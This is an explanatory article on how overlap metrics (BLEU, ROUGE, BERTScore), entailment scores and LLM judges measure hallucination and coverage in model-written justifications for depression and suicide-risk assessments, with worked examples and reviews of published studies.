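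Comparing scores between studies can mislead, even when the scales look the same. Song and colleagues' best student model scored 2.69 for reliability and MentalGLM-chat scored 2.57, but this doesn't show that the student model was more reliable. One strict rater could easily account for the 0.12 gap, and the two studies also defined a score of 1 differently and used different raters, languages and tasks.

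An average rating limits how many justifications can be very bad. On a scale from 0 to 3, the share of ratings that are 0 can't be more than 1 − average/3. This limit is 14% for MentalGLM-chat and 10% to 13% for Song and colleagues' filtered students, compared with 24% to 26% for the unfiltered ones. These are upper limits, so the true share could be zero in every case. They also don't cover smaller inventions, which might have been rated 1 or 2.

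The PTSD study and Adhikary and colleagues' study produced similar figures by coincidence. The 3.6% rate in the PTSD study converts to unsupported claims in about 23% of justifications, assuming errors are independent. In Adhikary and colleagues' study, 22% to 24% of each of the three models' summaries contained some hallucination, slight or serious. The first figure is based on majority votes on single claims, while the others are averages of five people's impressions of whole summaries. Adhikary and colleagues also counted nonsensical text and outside information as hallucination. The figures therefore don't show that about a quarter of such texts contain an invention, and they could have been far apart even if the models were equally good.

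Coverage is even harder to compare, because none of these six studies reports what proportion of an expert's list of evidence appeared in the justifications. Song and colleagues' professionality scores are the closest measure. They suggest that the filtered students usually included the critical symptoms but sometimes missed minor ones. The scores cover only evidence for depression, not evidence against risk.

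## How do BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore work, and why can they miss a false statement?

Expert ratings take time and money, so many researchers also score justifications with an overlap metric, which compares the generated text with an expert's reference justification. The score is usually between 0 and 1, and is higher when the two texts are more alike. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases. BERTScore compares word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words. For the invented post, justification A scores highest on BLEU and ROUGE even though it describes a plan that isn't in the post, while B scores lowest despite being true and complete.

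### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu introduced BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, so "poor sleep" is a 2-gram and "feels like a burden" is a 4-gram. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, give the precision for each length n as

p_n = Σ min(count in generated text, count in reference) / Σ count in generated text

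where both sums run over the different n-grams in the generated text. The "min" clips the count, so a word can't match more often than it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, a text that read only "plan plan plan" would have a perfect p₁.

Justification A and the reference have 14 words each (ignoring case and punctuation), and their first ten words are identical. A ends with "and describes a plan". Of those four words, only "plan" adds a match, because the reference doesn't contain "describes" and A's first ten words already match its only "and" and its only "a".

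| n | n-grams in A | Matches in the reference | p_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 11 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 13 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 0.64 |

BLEU-4 combines the four precisions and applies a brevity penalty (BP), since a very short text could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, or e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the generated text and r is the length of the reference. A has a penalty of e⁰ = 1 and a BLEU-4 of 0.69. Every n-gram in C matches, so its precisions are all 1, but it has only 5 words to the reference's 14, which lowers its score to e^(1 − 14/5) = 0.17.

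B shares the words "and", "a" and "plan" with the reference but no 2-gram, so p₂ is 0 and the whole score is 0. Some programs avoid such zeros by smoothing. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fractions for 2-grams and longer gives B a score of 0.07 and A a score of 0.71. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) explain in *BERTScore* that BLEU normally adds up the matches over a whole collection of texts before dividing, which makes a zero much less likely. BLEU therefore wasn't really designed to score a single justification.

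### ROUGE

*ROUGE* (2004), by Chin-Yew Lin, introduced a set of measures for comparing computer-written summaries with ones that people had written. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. ROUGE-N counts the same clipped matches as BLEU but divides by the number of n-grams in the reference:

ROUGE-N = Σ min(count in generated text, count in reference) / Σ count in reference

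This is recall, the share of the reference that the generated text reproduces. Many papers instead report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), which is about correcting errors in medical notes, uses this form of ROUGE-1. For single words it simplifies to

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in generated text + words in reference).

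A gets 22/28 = 0.79. B has 19 words and shares 3, so it gets 6/33 = 0.18. C gets 10/19 = 0.53.

ROUGE-1 ignores word order. In slides for the workshop at which ROUGE appeared, Lin (2004) compares two sentences with the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-N score because both share the word "police" and the phrase "the gunman" with the reference.

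ROUGE-L partly accounts for word order. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the LCS length divided by the length of the generated text, and recall is the LCS length divided by the length of the reference. The correct sentence about the gunman has an LCS of three words and a recall of 3/4, while the reversed sentence has an LCS of two words and a recall of 2/4.

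ROUGE-L doesn't help with the invented post, because the words that each justification shares with the reference are already in the same order.

| Justification | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invents a plan | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| B: true and complete | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| C: true but mentions only sleep | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

All four scores put the justifications in the same order, with the false one first and the best one last.

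### BERTScore

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore partly to handle paraphrases better than BLEU does. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second has the same meaning as the reference.

BERTScore first has a language model such as BERT turn each word, or piece of a word, into a vector. The vectors are contextual, so "plan" gets a slightly different vector in "denies any plan" than in "describes a plan". The program then measures the cosine similarity of every word in one text to every word in the other, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Finally, it matches each word to its most similar counterpart and averages the results. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the vectors of the m reference words, and y₁, y₂ and so on are those of the k generated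 words, then

R = (1/m) Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j)

P = (1/k) Σ_j max_i cos(x_i, y_j)

BERTScore F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The matching is called greedy because each word takes its best match regardless of the others, so two words can match the same one.

B should do better on this metric, since "insomnia" can now match "sleep" and "no" may partly match "denies". But the formula doesn't guarantee that B overtakes A, which still repeats ten words of the reference exactly. Suppose, with made-up similarities, that the 11 reference words found in A each match at 0.98, and that "but", "denies" and "any" each have a best match of 0.8. A's recall is then 0.94. If "denies" found nothing similar and scored 0, recall would still be 0.88, because "denies" is only one of the 14 reference words.

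BERTScore values also normally look high. Zhang and colleagues found that the raw scores fall in a narrow range and suggest rescaling them to (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.97 would become 0.80.

*Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) shows how narrow the range of BERTScores can be. The study tested models that write reports on lower-back scans. One model, MAIRA-2, began an example report by describing clear lungs. Its average BERTScore was 89.7 out of 100, compared with 91.6 for the best model on the same scans.

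### Why a false statement costs so little

BLEU and ROUGE give every word the same weight, even though some words matter more to a clinician. If a generated text and its reference each have n words, and k of the generated words have no match in the reference, the ROUGE-1 score is 1 − k/n. A differs from its reference in three of 14 words. In a 100-word justification, the same three-word change would leave a score of 0.97.

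BERTScore has an optional weighting that makes rare words count more. A word's weight is −log of the share of references that contain it. In clinical text, this may give too little weight to "denies", which is a standard word. If half the references contain it, its weight is 0.69, compared with 4.6 for a word found in one reference in a hundred.

The metrics also don't take the post as input. If a justification repeats the reference exactly and then adds "and says they are just tired", which is true but which the expert left out, ROUGE-1 falls from 1 to 0.82 and BLEU-4 falls from 1 to 0.67. The scores are the same if it instead adds the invented claim "and has attempted suicide once before". Each addition has six words, none of which match the reference, so the formulas can't distinguish a true observation from a false one.

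Scores therefore depend heavily on the expert's wording. Suppose a second expert had summed up the post as "Insomnia, and a feeling that others would be better off without them, but no plan." B's ROUGE-1 against this reference is 0.76 and A's is 0.21, which reverses the ranking. Collecting several references helps, but not always enough. With multiple references, Zhang and colleagues keep a text's highest score, and under that rule A would still score higher than B, by 0.79 to 0.76.

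The reference may also be wrong. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) had clinicians check 40 expert-written notes from a widely used collection of medical consultations. The researchers then reviewed every disagreement between the clinicians and an LLM judge. They found that 32 of the notes contained at least one hallucinated sentence, and all 40 left out something relevant that the patient and doctor had discussed. The reviewers could see the judge's output, which may have raised the error count. One note describes an examination of the left wrist of a patient who had come about pain in the right arm. A model that copied this mistake would overlap more with the reference than one that corrected it.

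### Tests with planted errors

Several teams have measured the problem by deliberately changing a text and checking how far its score falls. None of the tests below used mental-health justifications, but the formulas are the same. Palau and colleagues altered reference reports on spine scans in ways that either changed or kept the diagnosis.

| Change | Intended effect on meaning | Fall in BERTScore |
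|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a negation, such as "no disc herniation is present" | Changed | 6.6% |
| Move a finding to a different part of the spine | Changed | 5.3% |
| Exchange medical terms | Changed | 5.5% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Kept | 6.6% |
| Add standard headings or repeat sentences | Kept | 11.5% |

Reversing a diagnosis lowered the score no more than a harmless paraphrase did, and only about half as much as superficial changes in structure. The paraphrases lowered BLEU by 14.2%. Two of the results are open to question. Palau and colleagues count replacing "stenosis" with "narrowing" as a change of meaning, although a stenosis is a narrowing, and they treat "disc bulge" and "disc protrusion" as synonyms, which many radiologists would not. The results for negation and location don't have this problem.

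Gupta and colleagues, who work for a company that sells note-writing software, planted one fault at a time in the same 40 notes and compared each altered note with its original.

| Planted fault | Fall in ROUGE-1 | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Invented normal finding from a physical examination | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Patient's sex swapped | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Brand names of drugs in lower case | 0.000 | 0.001 |
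| Patient's main complaint rewritten as a long narrative | 0.030 | 0.023 |

Small drops in score are expected when most of a long note stays the same. The relative sizes of the drops are a more serious problem. A wordy style lowered scores about twice as much as an invented finding did, and the wrong sex lowered BERTScore as little as a missing capital letter did.

Adding more errors doesn't necessarily lower a score much either. When *CTest-Metric* (2026) inserted multiple errors into reports of CT scans, BERTScore fell by only about 0.02. Two scores made for radiology, GREEN and F1-RadGraph, fell by 0.61 and 0.40, but at the lowest level of error they also fell by less than 0.1.

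*ReEvalMed* (2025) also reports that BERTScore penalises clinically significant errors too little, but it found the metric resistant to superficial changes, whereas Palau and colleagues did not. The kind of rewording probably matters, because a synonym is close in meaning to the word it replaces, while an added heading introduces words that have no counterpart in the reference.

BERTScore handles negation poorly, partly because of the language model it relies on. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes an experiment in which BERT filled in a missing category word, as in "a robin is a ...", and gave the same kind of answer for "a robin is not a ...". BERTScore also has difficulty with opposites, because they occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports an average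 BERTScore of 0.85 for translations with one error that seriously distorted the sentiment.

BERTScore can also miss wrong numbers. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that BERTScore gives 0.97 to a pair of sentences that differ only in whether revenue rose by 2% or 20%. It also scored "Revenue increased by 4%" as closer to a version with "40%" than to one with "3.56%", apparently because greedy matching pairs "4" with "40". BERTScore could similarly give a high score to a justification that turns two sleepless nights into twenty.

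Anschütz and colleagues tried to repair such metrics by training them on pairs of sentences with opposite meanings. One of their models compares whole sentences by cosine similarity. Its sensitivity to negation, a measure of how far the score falls when someone alters a translation, rose from 0.14 to 0.65. But its sensitivity to replaced names fell from 0.12 to 0.04, and its sensitivity to replaced numbers rose only from 0.01 to 0.02. Training a metric to detect one kind of error doesn't seem to help it detect others.

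### When a small fall is enough

A small drop in score would be enough if the true text always scored higher than the false one. It often does when the two texts are otherwise identical. In *DEMETR* (2022), a set of tests for translation metrics, BERTScore ranked the intact sentence above one with swapped words 98.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for BLEU.

But two models seldom write the same justification with one word changed, and ordinary differences in wording can easily outweigh the small penalty for a false fact. Huang and colleagues' results show this effect for numbers. Among versions of one sentence, BERTScore rated the version with the nearest number as more similar than the one with the furthest in 83% to 92% of cases. For pairs built from different sentences, it gave the higher score to the pair with the smaller change in only 48% to 67% of cases, where guessing would get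 50%.

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable test on pairs of questions that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" do. BLEU had an AUC of 0.527, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. BERTScore did better, with an AUC of 0.685, but that means it scored a true paraphrase higher than a false one only about 69% of the time.

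### What the metrics are good for

Overlap metrics are fast. Zhang and colleagues' program scored 192.5 pairs of sentences a second on one graphics card, so 10,000 pairs would take under a minute, and BLEU is faster still. The metrics also give the same two texts the same score every time if the software and settings stay fixed, whereas experts may disagree with one another. This consistency makes the metrics useful for detecting changes. If a model's average score drops suddenly after an update, someone should read the new justifications, although the drop may only reflect a new style.

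Overlap is most meaningful for extracted quotations, where the words are supposed to match exactly and a paraphrase is a mistake. If an expert highlights "Everyone would be better off without me" and a model highlights "better off without me", precision is 4/4, recall is 4/7 and F1 is 0.73. These scores fairly describe a correct but incomplete quotation.

Even then, the score can understate the effect of a missing word. If the expert highlights "I'm not planning anything", the misleading quotation "planning anything" still gets an F1 of 0.67.

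## How closely do automatic scores follow expert ratings?

Tests with planted errors show that overlap metrics can miss a false statement, but they don't show how well the metrics score justifications written by models. Researchers can measure this by having people rate a set of justifications, scoring the same set automatically and calculating the correlation between the two. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in the ratings that the metric accounts for, so even an r of 0.4 leaves 84% unexplained.

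### An early test on ChatGPT's explanations

*Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* reports such a test from 2023. ChatGPT and InstructGPT-3, a smaller, older OpenAI model, judged whether each post's writer was likely to have depression or stress and explained each answer. Three annotators scored each explanation from 0 to 3.

On the 121 posts that both models had classified correctly, ChatGPT's explanations averaged almost 3 for fluency, over 2.7 for reliability and over 2.5 for completeness. InstructGPT-3 averaged less than 1 for fluency and less than 0.5 for completeness, and many of its answers gave a diagnosis with no explanation. On the 42 posts that ChatGPT had misclassified, its explanations were just as fluent, but more than half scored below 1 for reliability.

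At least two of the three annotators gave the same score in 96% of the ratings for ChatGPT's correct labels. That figure is high partly because three people choosing among four scores at random would produce such a majority 62.5% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.58 for reliability and 0.40 for completeness on the correct labels, and 0.34 and 0.38 on the wrong ones.

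The next table gives the correlations for ChatGPT's correct labels. BERTScore appears four times because it can use word vectors from different language models, two of them trained on mental-health text. GPT3-Score and BART-Score use a language model to estimate how probable a text is.

| Metric | Fluency | Reliability | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
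| ROUGE-1 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| BERTScore (BERT) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore (RoBERTa) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| BERTScore (MentalBERT) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| BERTScore (MentalRoBERTa) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| GPT3-Score | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| BART-Score | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

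BART-Score did best on every scale, but it accounted for only about 16% of the variation in the reliability ratings. Most of these explanations had nearly full marks, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlation, but not by enough to explain these results. With kappa as a rough stand-in for one rater's reliability, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.81, so a perfect metric would still correlate with that average at about 0.9.

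The results for the other two sets of explanations were quite different.

| Metric | ChatGPT, wrong labels: reliability | ChatGPT, wrong labels: completeness | InstructGPT-3: reliability | InstructGPT-3: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
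| BERTScore (BERT) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| BERTScore (RoBERTa) | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| BERTScore (MentalBERT) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore (MentalRoBERTa) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| GPT3-Score | 0.03 | 0.39 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| BART-Score | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

BART-Score's correlation with reliability fell from 0.40 to −0.11 when ChatGPT's labels were wrong. The second figure is based on only 42 explanations and has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.20, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. BART-Score had seemed the best metric, yet it no longer tracked reliability on the explanations that most needed checking. BLEU-1 and ROUGE-2, which only count shared words, did about as well as the best BERT-based scores, although the paper suggests that BERT-based scores are better at recognizing false meanings.

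In all 30 combinations of metric and set, the scores had a higher correlation with completeness than with reliability, though sometimes only slightly. The scores seem to follow coverage more closely than truth. One likely reason is that the metrics appear to have compared each explanation with the post, not an expert's text, so explanations that repeated more of the post scored higher.

Using the post as the reference also changes the results for the invented post. Justification A, which contains the fabricated plan, shares no words with the post and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0. Justification B, the accurate one, repeats "would be better off without" and now scores higher, at 0.26. But "The writer says everyone would be better off without them and is planning something" gets 0.41, partly because "planning" is in the post.

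ChatGPT made a similar mistake with a real post. The writer had quoted someone else's account of a young woman who couldn't leave an unfaithful boyfriend. ChatGPT attributed the young woman's troubles to the writer and concluded that the writer was severely stressed, although most of the details it gave were in the post.

The metrics did better at ranking whole groups of explanations. On every metric, ChatGPT's explanations averaged higher than InstructGPT-3's for the same 121 posts, and higher when ChatGPT's labels were right than when they were wrong. However, the posts ChatGPT misclassified were longer, which can lower ROUGE by itself. Some differences were also small. BERTScore with RoBERTa averaged 0.834 for ChatGPT's explanations with correct labels, 0.825 for those with wrong labels and 0.814 for InstructGPT-3's explanations.

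Later studies add evidence of other kinds, though the ones below don't report how their metrics correlate with expert ratings of individual explanations.

### Suicide-risk explanations and expert references

*Natural Language Explanations for Suicide Risk Classification Using Large Language Models* (Stern, Goh and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations from four open models with ones that people had written. Five PhD students in psychology each chose a risk level for three Reddit users and explained it, then did the same for three posts from a second collection. Each collection therefore had only about 15 reference explanations. The students' agreement on the risk level was 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha), so a model could lose points for justifying a level that another student would have chosen.

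| Model | Classification F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-1, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 Chat 13B | 0.34 | 0.230 | 0.442 | 0.391 |
| WizardLM 13B | 0.41 | 0.276 | 0.482 | 0.514 |
| Speechless 13B | 0.41 | 0.272 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat 70B | 0.32 | 0.265 | 0.495 | 0.525 |

LLaMA 2 Chat 70B had the highest ROUGE-1 on both collections but was the worst at choosing the risk level. The models' average ROUGE-1 was between 0.20 and 0.27 for each of the four risk levels, but between 0.44 and 0.50 for the whole first collection. The paper doesn't explain this difference, although an average over all the posts can't be higher than the highest group average.

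The explanations themselves are more informative. In one example, a writer reports sadness, loneliness, trouble at school and "some thoughts of suicide". LLaMA 2 Chat 13B added a history of cutting, which Stern and colleagues identify as a hallucination. WizardLM and LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, the two models with the highest ROUGE-1 scores, also made errors that Stern and colleagues don't mention. WizardLM wrote "no explicit mention or plan for suicide", although the writer mentions suicidal thoughts, and LLaMA 2 Chat 70B added a loss of interest in activities the writer used to enjoy, which isn't in the post.

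A psychology professor on the team read some of the explanations and noticed that the models gave too little weight to previous suicide attempts and too much to self-harm without suicidal intent. Neither BLEU nor ROUGE could have revealed this. The scores were low partly because some of the students had written in phrases and incomplete sentences, which is unrelated to the weighting problem.

### Quotations that experts judged

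*Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media* describes models that explain a positive label by quoting the post, the use to which overlap metrics are best suited. The best model on the combined data scored 0.57 on ROUGE-L, 0.54 on BLEU and 0.50 on Token F1, which measures how many quoted words match the reference.

Two psychologists and a speech therapist then read 209 of its explanations. Individually, they judged 73%, 53% and 77% of the explanations relevant to a depressive symptom, and at least two of the three accepted 154, or 74%. Because 74% is an acceptance rate and 0.57 is an average overlap, the gap between them doesn't prove that the metrics were wrong. But a model can easily lose overlap by quoting a different, equally good sentence. In one of the two datasets, the posts averaged 515 tokens and had barely more than one reference quotation each.

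Results for GPT-3.5 support this explanation. Only 1.5% of its quotations failed to match the post exactly, yet its ROUGE-L was 0.28 and its Token F1 was 0.19. Its low overlap scores were therefore almost never due to invented words. It usually quoted different sentences from the ones the annotators had marked, or different parts of the same sentences.

The expert ratings were not a very reliable standard either, because the three experts often disagreed. They all accepted 86 explanations, all rejected 25, and split on the other 98. The paper reports that pairs of experts agreed 69% of the time on average, which corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.29. One explanation they rejected came from a post about emergency workers and seemed to concern suicidal thoughts, but the experts found that it gave no information about that symptom.

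### Evidence for a given suicide risk level

The CLPsych 2024 competition used one automatic measure for quotations and another for summaries. For the quotations, Chim and colleagues matched each expert phrase e with the most similar phrase h that a team had submitted. If E is the set of expert phrases, H the set of submitted phrases, and R_BERT and P_BERT are BERTScore recall and precision, then

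Recall = (1/|E|) Σ_e max_h R_BERT(e, h)

Precision = (1/|H|) Σ_h max_e P_BERT(e, h)

A team could raise its recall by submitting long passages, since these are likely to include the words the experts highlighted. Chim and colleagues therefore also report a weighted recall. If a team submitted more tokens for a user than the experts had highlighted, the weighted recall multiplies the team's recall by the ratio of highlighted to submitted tokens.

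| Team | Recall | Precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SophiaADS | 0.944 | 0.906 | 0.489 |
| UZH_CLyp | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.742 |
| MHNLP | 0.910 | 0.888 | 0.197 |
| SCALAR-NITK | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.784 |

MHNLP and UZH_CLyp had the same recall, but the weighted scores suggest that MHNLP typically submitted several times as much text as the experts had highlighted. Precision should fall when a team submits extra text, but the two teams' precision differed by only 0.028 because BERTScore gives high values to almost any pair of similar texts. The main ranking used unweighted recall, so it didn't penalise teams for submitting most of a post.

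For summaries, the organisers used an entailment model, which estimates the probabilities that one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. If S is the set of sentences in the submitted summary and G the set in the expert's summary, then

Consistency = (1/(|S| × |G|)) Σ_s Σ_g (1 − P(s contradicts g))

Contradiction = (1/|S|) Σ_s max_g P(s contradicts g)

The consistency score averages over every pair of sentences, while the contradiction score uses only the worst match for each submitted sentence. The teams' most consistent submissions scored from 0.873 to 0.979 on consistency and from 0.060 to 0.233 on contradiction.

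The high consistency scores don't show that the summaries were free of serious contradictions. If both summaries have ten sentences, one flat contradiction affects one of the hundred sentence pairs and lowers consistency by about 0.01. The gap between first and sixth place was only 0.006. The contradiction score is more sensitive, but Chim and colleagues expected even good summaries to have some contradiction, because a person's posts can contain both signs of risk and reasons for hope.

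Consistency was also lower on average for lower-risk users. Chim and colleagues suggest that the absence of risk, and what protects a person from it, may be harder to describe.

### An invention that contradicts nothing

Suppose an expert's reference for the invented post has three sentences, which say that the writer reports poor sleep, feels like a burden and denies any plan. Suppose also that an entailment model gives a contradiction probability of 0.97 to the pair "describes a plan" and "denies any plan", and 0.01 to every other pair.

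| Submitted sentences | Consistency | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep; burden; no plan | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Poor sleep; burden; describes a plan (A) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Poor sleep only (C) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Poor sleep; burden; has attempted suicide before | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A gets low scores here, although ROUGE and BLEU rated it above the true justifications. But the invented suicide attempt doesn't lower the scores. The entailment model correctly labels it "neutral", because someone can have attempted suicide in the past and have no plan now. The fault is in the formula, which treats neutral sentences as consistent and would give the same scores to a summary about an unrelated topic.

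A stricter formula could use the post as the premise and require it to support each sentence. This would catch the invented attempt, but it would also flag general clinical statements and perhaps fair inferences, so someone would still have to review the results.

*A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models*, a paper from the competition, reports that MentaLLaMA tended to insert words such as "stuck" and "bother" whatever the post was about. One writer mentioned jumping on a train and a father who might not take them to a TV show, and MentaLLaMA's summary described someone who felt stuck and bothered by others. The team tried generating summaries with both MentaLLaMA and a general model, SOLAR, and having an automatic evaluator choose between them. The evaluator chose MentaLLaMA for 32 of the 125 users, and consistency was 0.970, compared with 0.973 for SOLAR alone.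 If nothing else changed, those 32 summaries scored only about 0.01 lower on average than the ones they replaced. The evaluator may have chosen MentaLLaMA's better summaries, but a score this insensitive was unlikely to reveal the inserted words.

The next two editions moved away from risk labels. The 2025 competition asked for evidence of helpful and harmful mental states, as Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task*. In 2026 teams had to summarise how such states changed over a series of posts. Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina (2026), in *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026*, describe a different contradiction score for that edition:

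Contradiction (2026) = max_s (1/|G|) Σ_g P(s contradicts g)

This formula first averages over the expert's sentences and then takes the score of the worst submitted sentence, which makes padding less effective. If A had seven more harmless sentences, its 2024 contradiction score would drop from 0.33 to 0.11, but its 2026 score would stay at 0.33. The invented suicide attempt would still score 0.01.

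The 2026 competition added ROUGE-L recall and BERTScore recall to measure coverage. The overall score in the next table matches the average of consistency, 1 − contradiction and the two recall scores.

| System | Consistency | Contradiction | ROUGE-L recall | BERTScore recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyanov and colleagues, 1 | 0.692 | 0.819 | 0.220 | 0.279 | 0.343 |
| Buyanov and colleagues, 2 | 0.659 | 0.885 | 0.235 | 0.303 | 0.328 |
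| Buyanov and colleagues, 3 | 0.857 | 0.571 | 0.078 | 0.147 | 0.378 |
| Winning team | 0.801 | 0.659 | 0.266 | 0.345 | 0.438 |

The third system, which used a small model and a short prompt, had by far the lowest recall of the team's three but the best overall score. A summary that leaves out most of the expert's content has fewer opportunities to contradict it, and here having fewer contradictions raised the score more than the lost coverage lowered it. Buyanov and colleagues warn that strong automatic scores don't rule out omissions or plausible but unsupported statements.

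However, coverage and consistency can improve together. In *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026) gave example summaries to a larger model, along with labels for the mental states in the posts. Adding predicted labels for the test posts raised consistency from 0.789 to 0.818 and ROUGE recall from 0.292 to 0.305.

### A combined score for depression explanations

Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, took a more clinical approach. Mental-health professionals highlighted the signs of depression in 1,017 social-media posts and assigned them to 12 symptoms. Three leading models of the time then explained whether each post showed depression, either with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or with a few (few-shot). The score for an explanation is

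Quality = 0.3 × span recall + 0.4 × symptom F1 + 0.3 × (coherence / 5)

Span recall is the share of highlighted phrases that appear in the explanation, allowing for small differences in wording. Symptom F1 compares the symptoms in the explanation with the ones the professionals chose. GPT-4.1 rated the coherence of explanations, including its own, from 1 to 5.

| Model | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence | Quality |
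|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.932 | 0.700 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, zero-shot | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.936 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4.1, few-shot | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.987 | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, few-shot | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.934 | 0.717 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, few-shot | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.952 | 0.670 |

Coherence adds almost exactly 0.30 to every total, so it raises the scores without separating the models. If the totals included only the two measures that use the professionals' annotations, with the same relative weights, they would be between 0.53 and 0.60.

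The formula also has no term for invented statements. One writer in the dataset mentions going a day without eating. GPT-4.1's zero-shot explanation quotes this and adds "possibly significant weight loss", which the post doesn't mention. The explanation contains all five phrases that the professionals highlighted, so its span recall is 1. Four of the six symptoms it names are among the professionals' five, so its symptom F1 is 0.73. If it got full marks for coherence, its quality score would be 0.89.

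Removing the weight loss wouldn't change the first two measures, because the explanation would still name a change in appetite. Adding a previous suicide attempt wouldn't change them either, because both the explanation and the professionals' list already include suicidal thoughts. Symptom F1 penalises an invented detail only if it adds a symptom that isn't on the list.

Coherence is therefore the only part of the score that could reflect these inventions. GPT-4.1 was told to consider whether the explanation interprets the post's emotional content accurately and ties its phrases correctly to symptoms. But a one-point deduction would lower the quality score by only 0.06, and GPT-4.1 rarely deducted anything. If it gave whole-number ratings, an average of 4.93 means that at least 93% of the explanations got full marks. Yet the models left out between 38% and 55% of the phrases that the professionals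 had highlighted.

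## Can a language model do the rating instead?

An LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate a model's output, can rate far more justifications than a panel of clinicians. Its accuracy depends a lot on what it has to check. Some judges agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with one another, while others have missed nine out of ten hallucinations.

### Checking one claim at a time

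The usual procedure resembles what the human raters did in the PTSD study:

1. A model splits the justification into claims that each state one fact and make sense alone. "They deny it" has to become "The writer denies having a plan", and the denial must survive the split.
2. The judge compares each claim with the source text and labels it supported, contradicted or not in the text.
3. For each justification, a program divides the number of faulty claims by the number of all claims.
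4. The program averages these shares over all the justifications.

Suppose justification A also claimed a previous suicide attempt.

| Claim | Closest words in the post | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The writer reports poor sleep | "I haven't slept properly in weeks" | Supported |
| The writer feels like a burden | "Everyone would be better off without me" | Supported, if the judge accepts the paraphrase |
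| The writer describes a plan | "I'm not planning anything" | Contradicted |
| The writer has attempted suicide before | None | Not in the text |

The hallucination rate is 2/4 if both faulty labels count and 1/4 if only contradictions count. The entailment scores from the CLPsych 2024 competition couldn't detect the invented attempt, but here it gets a separate label.

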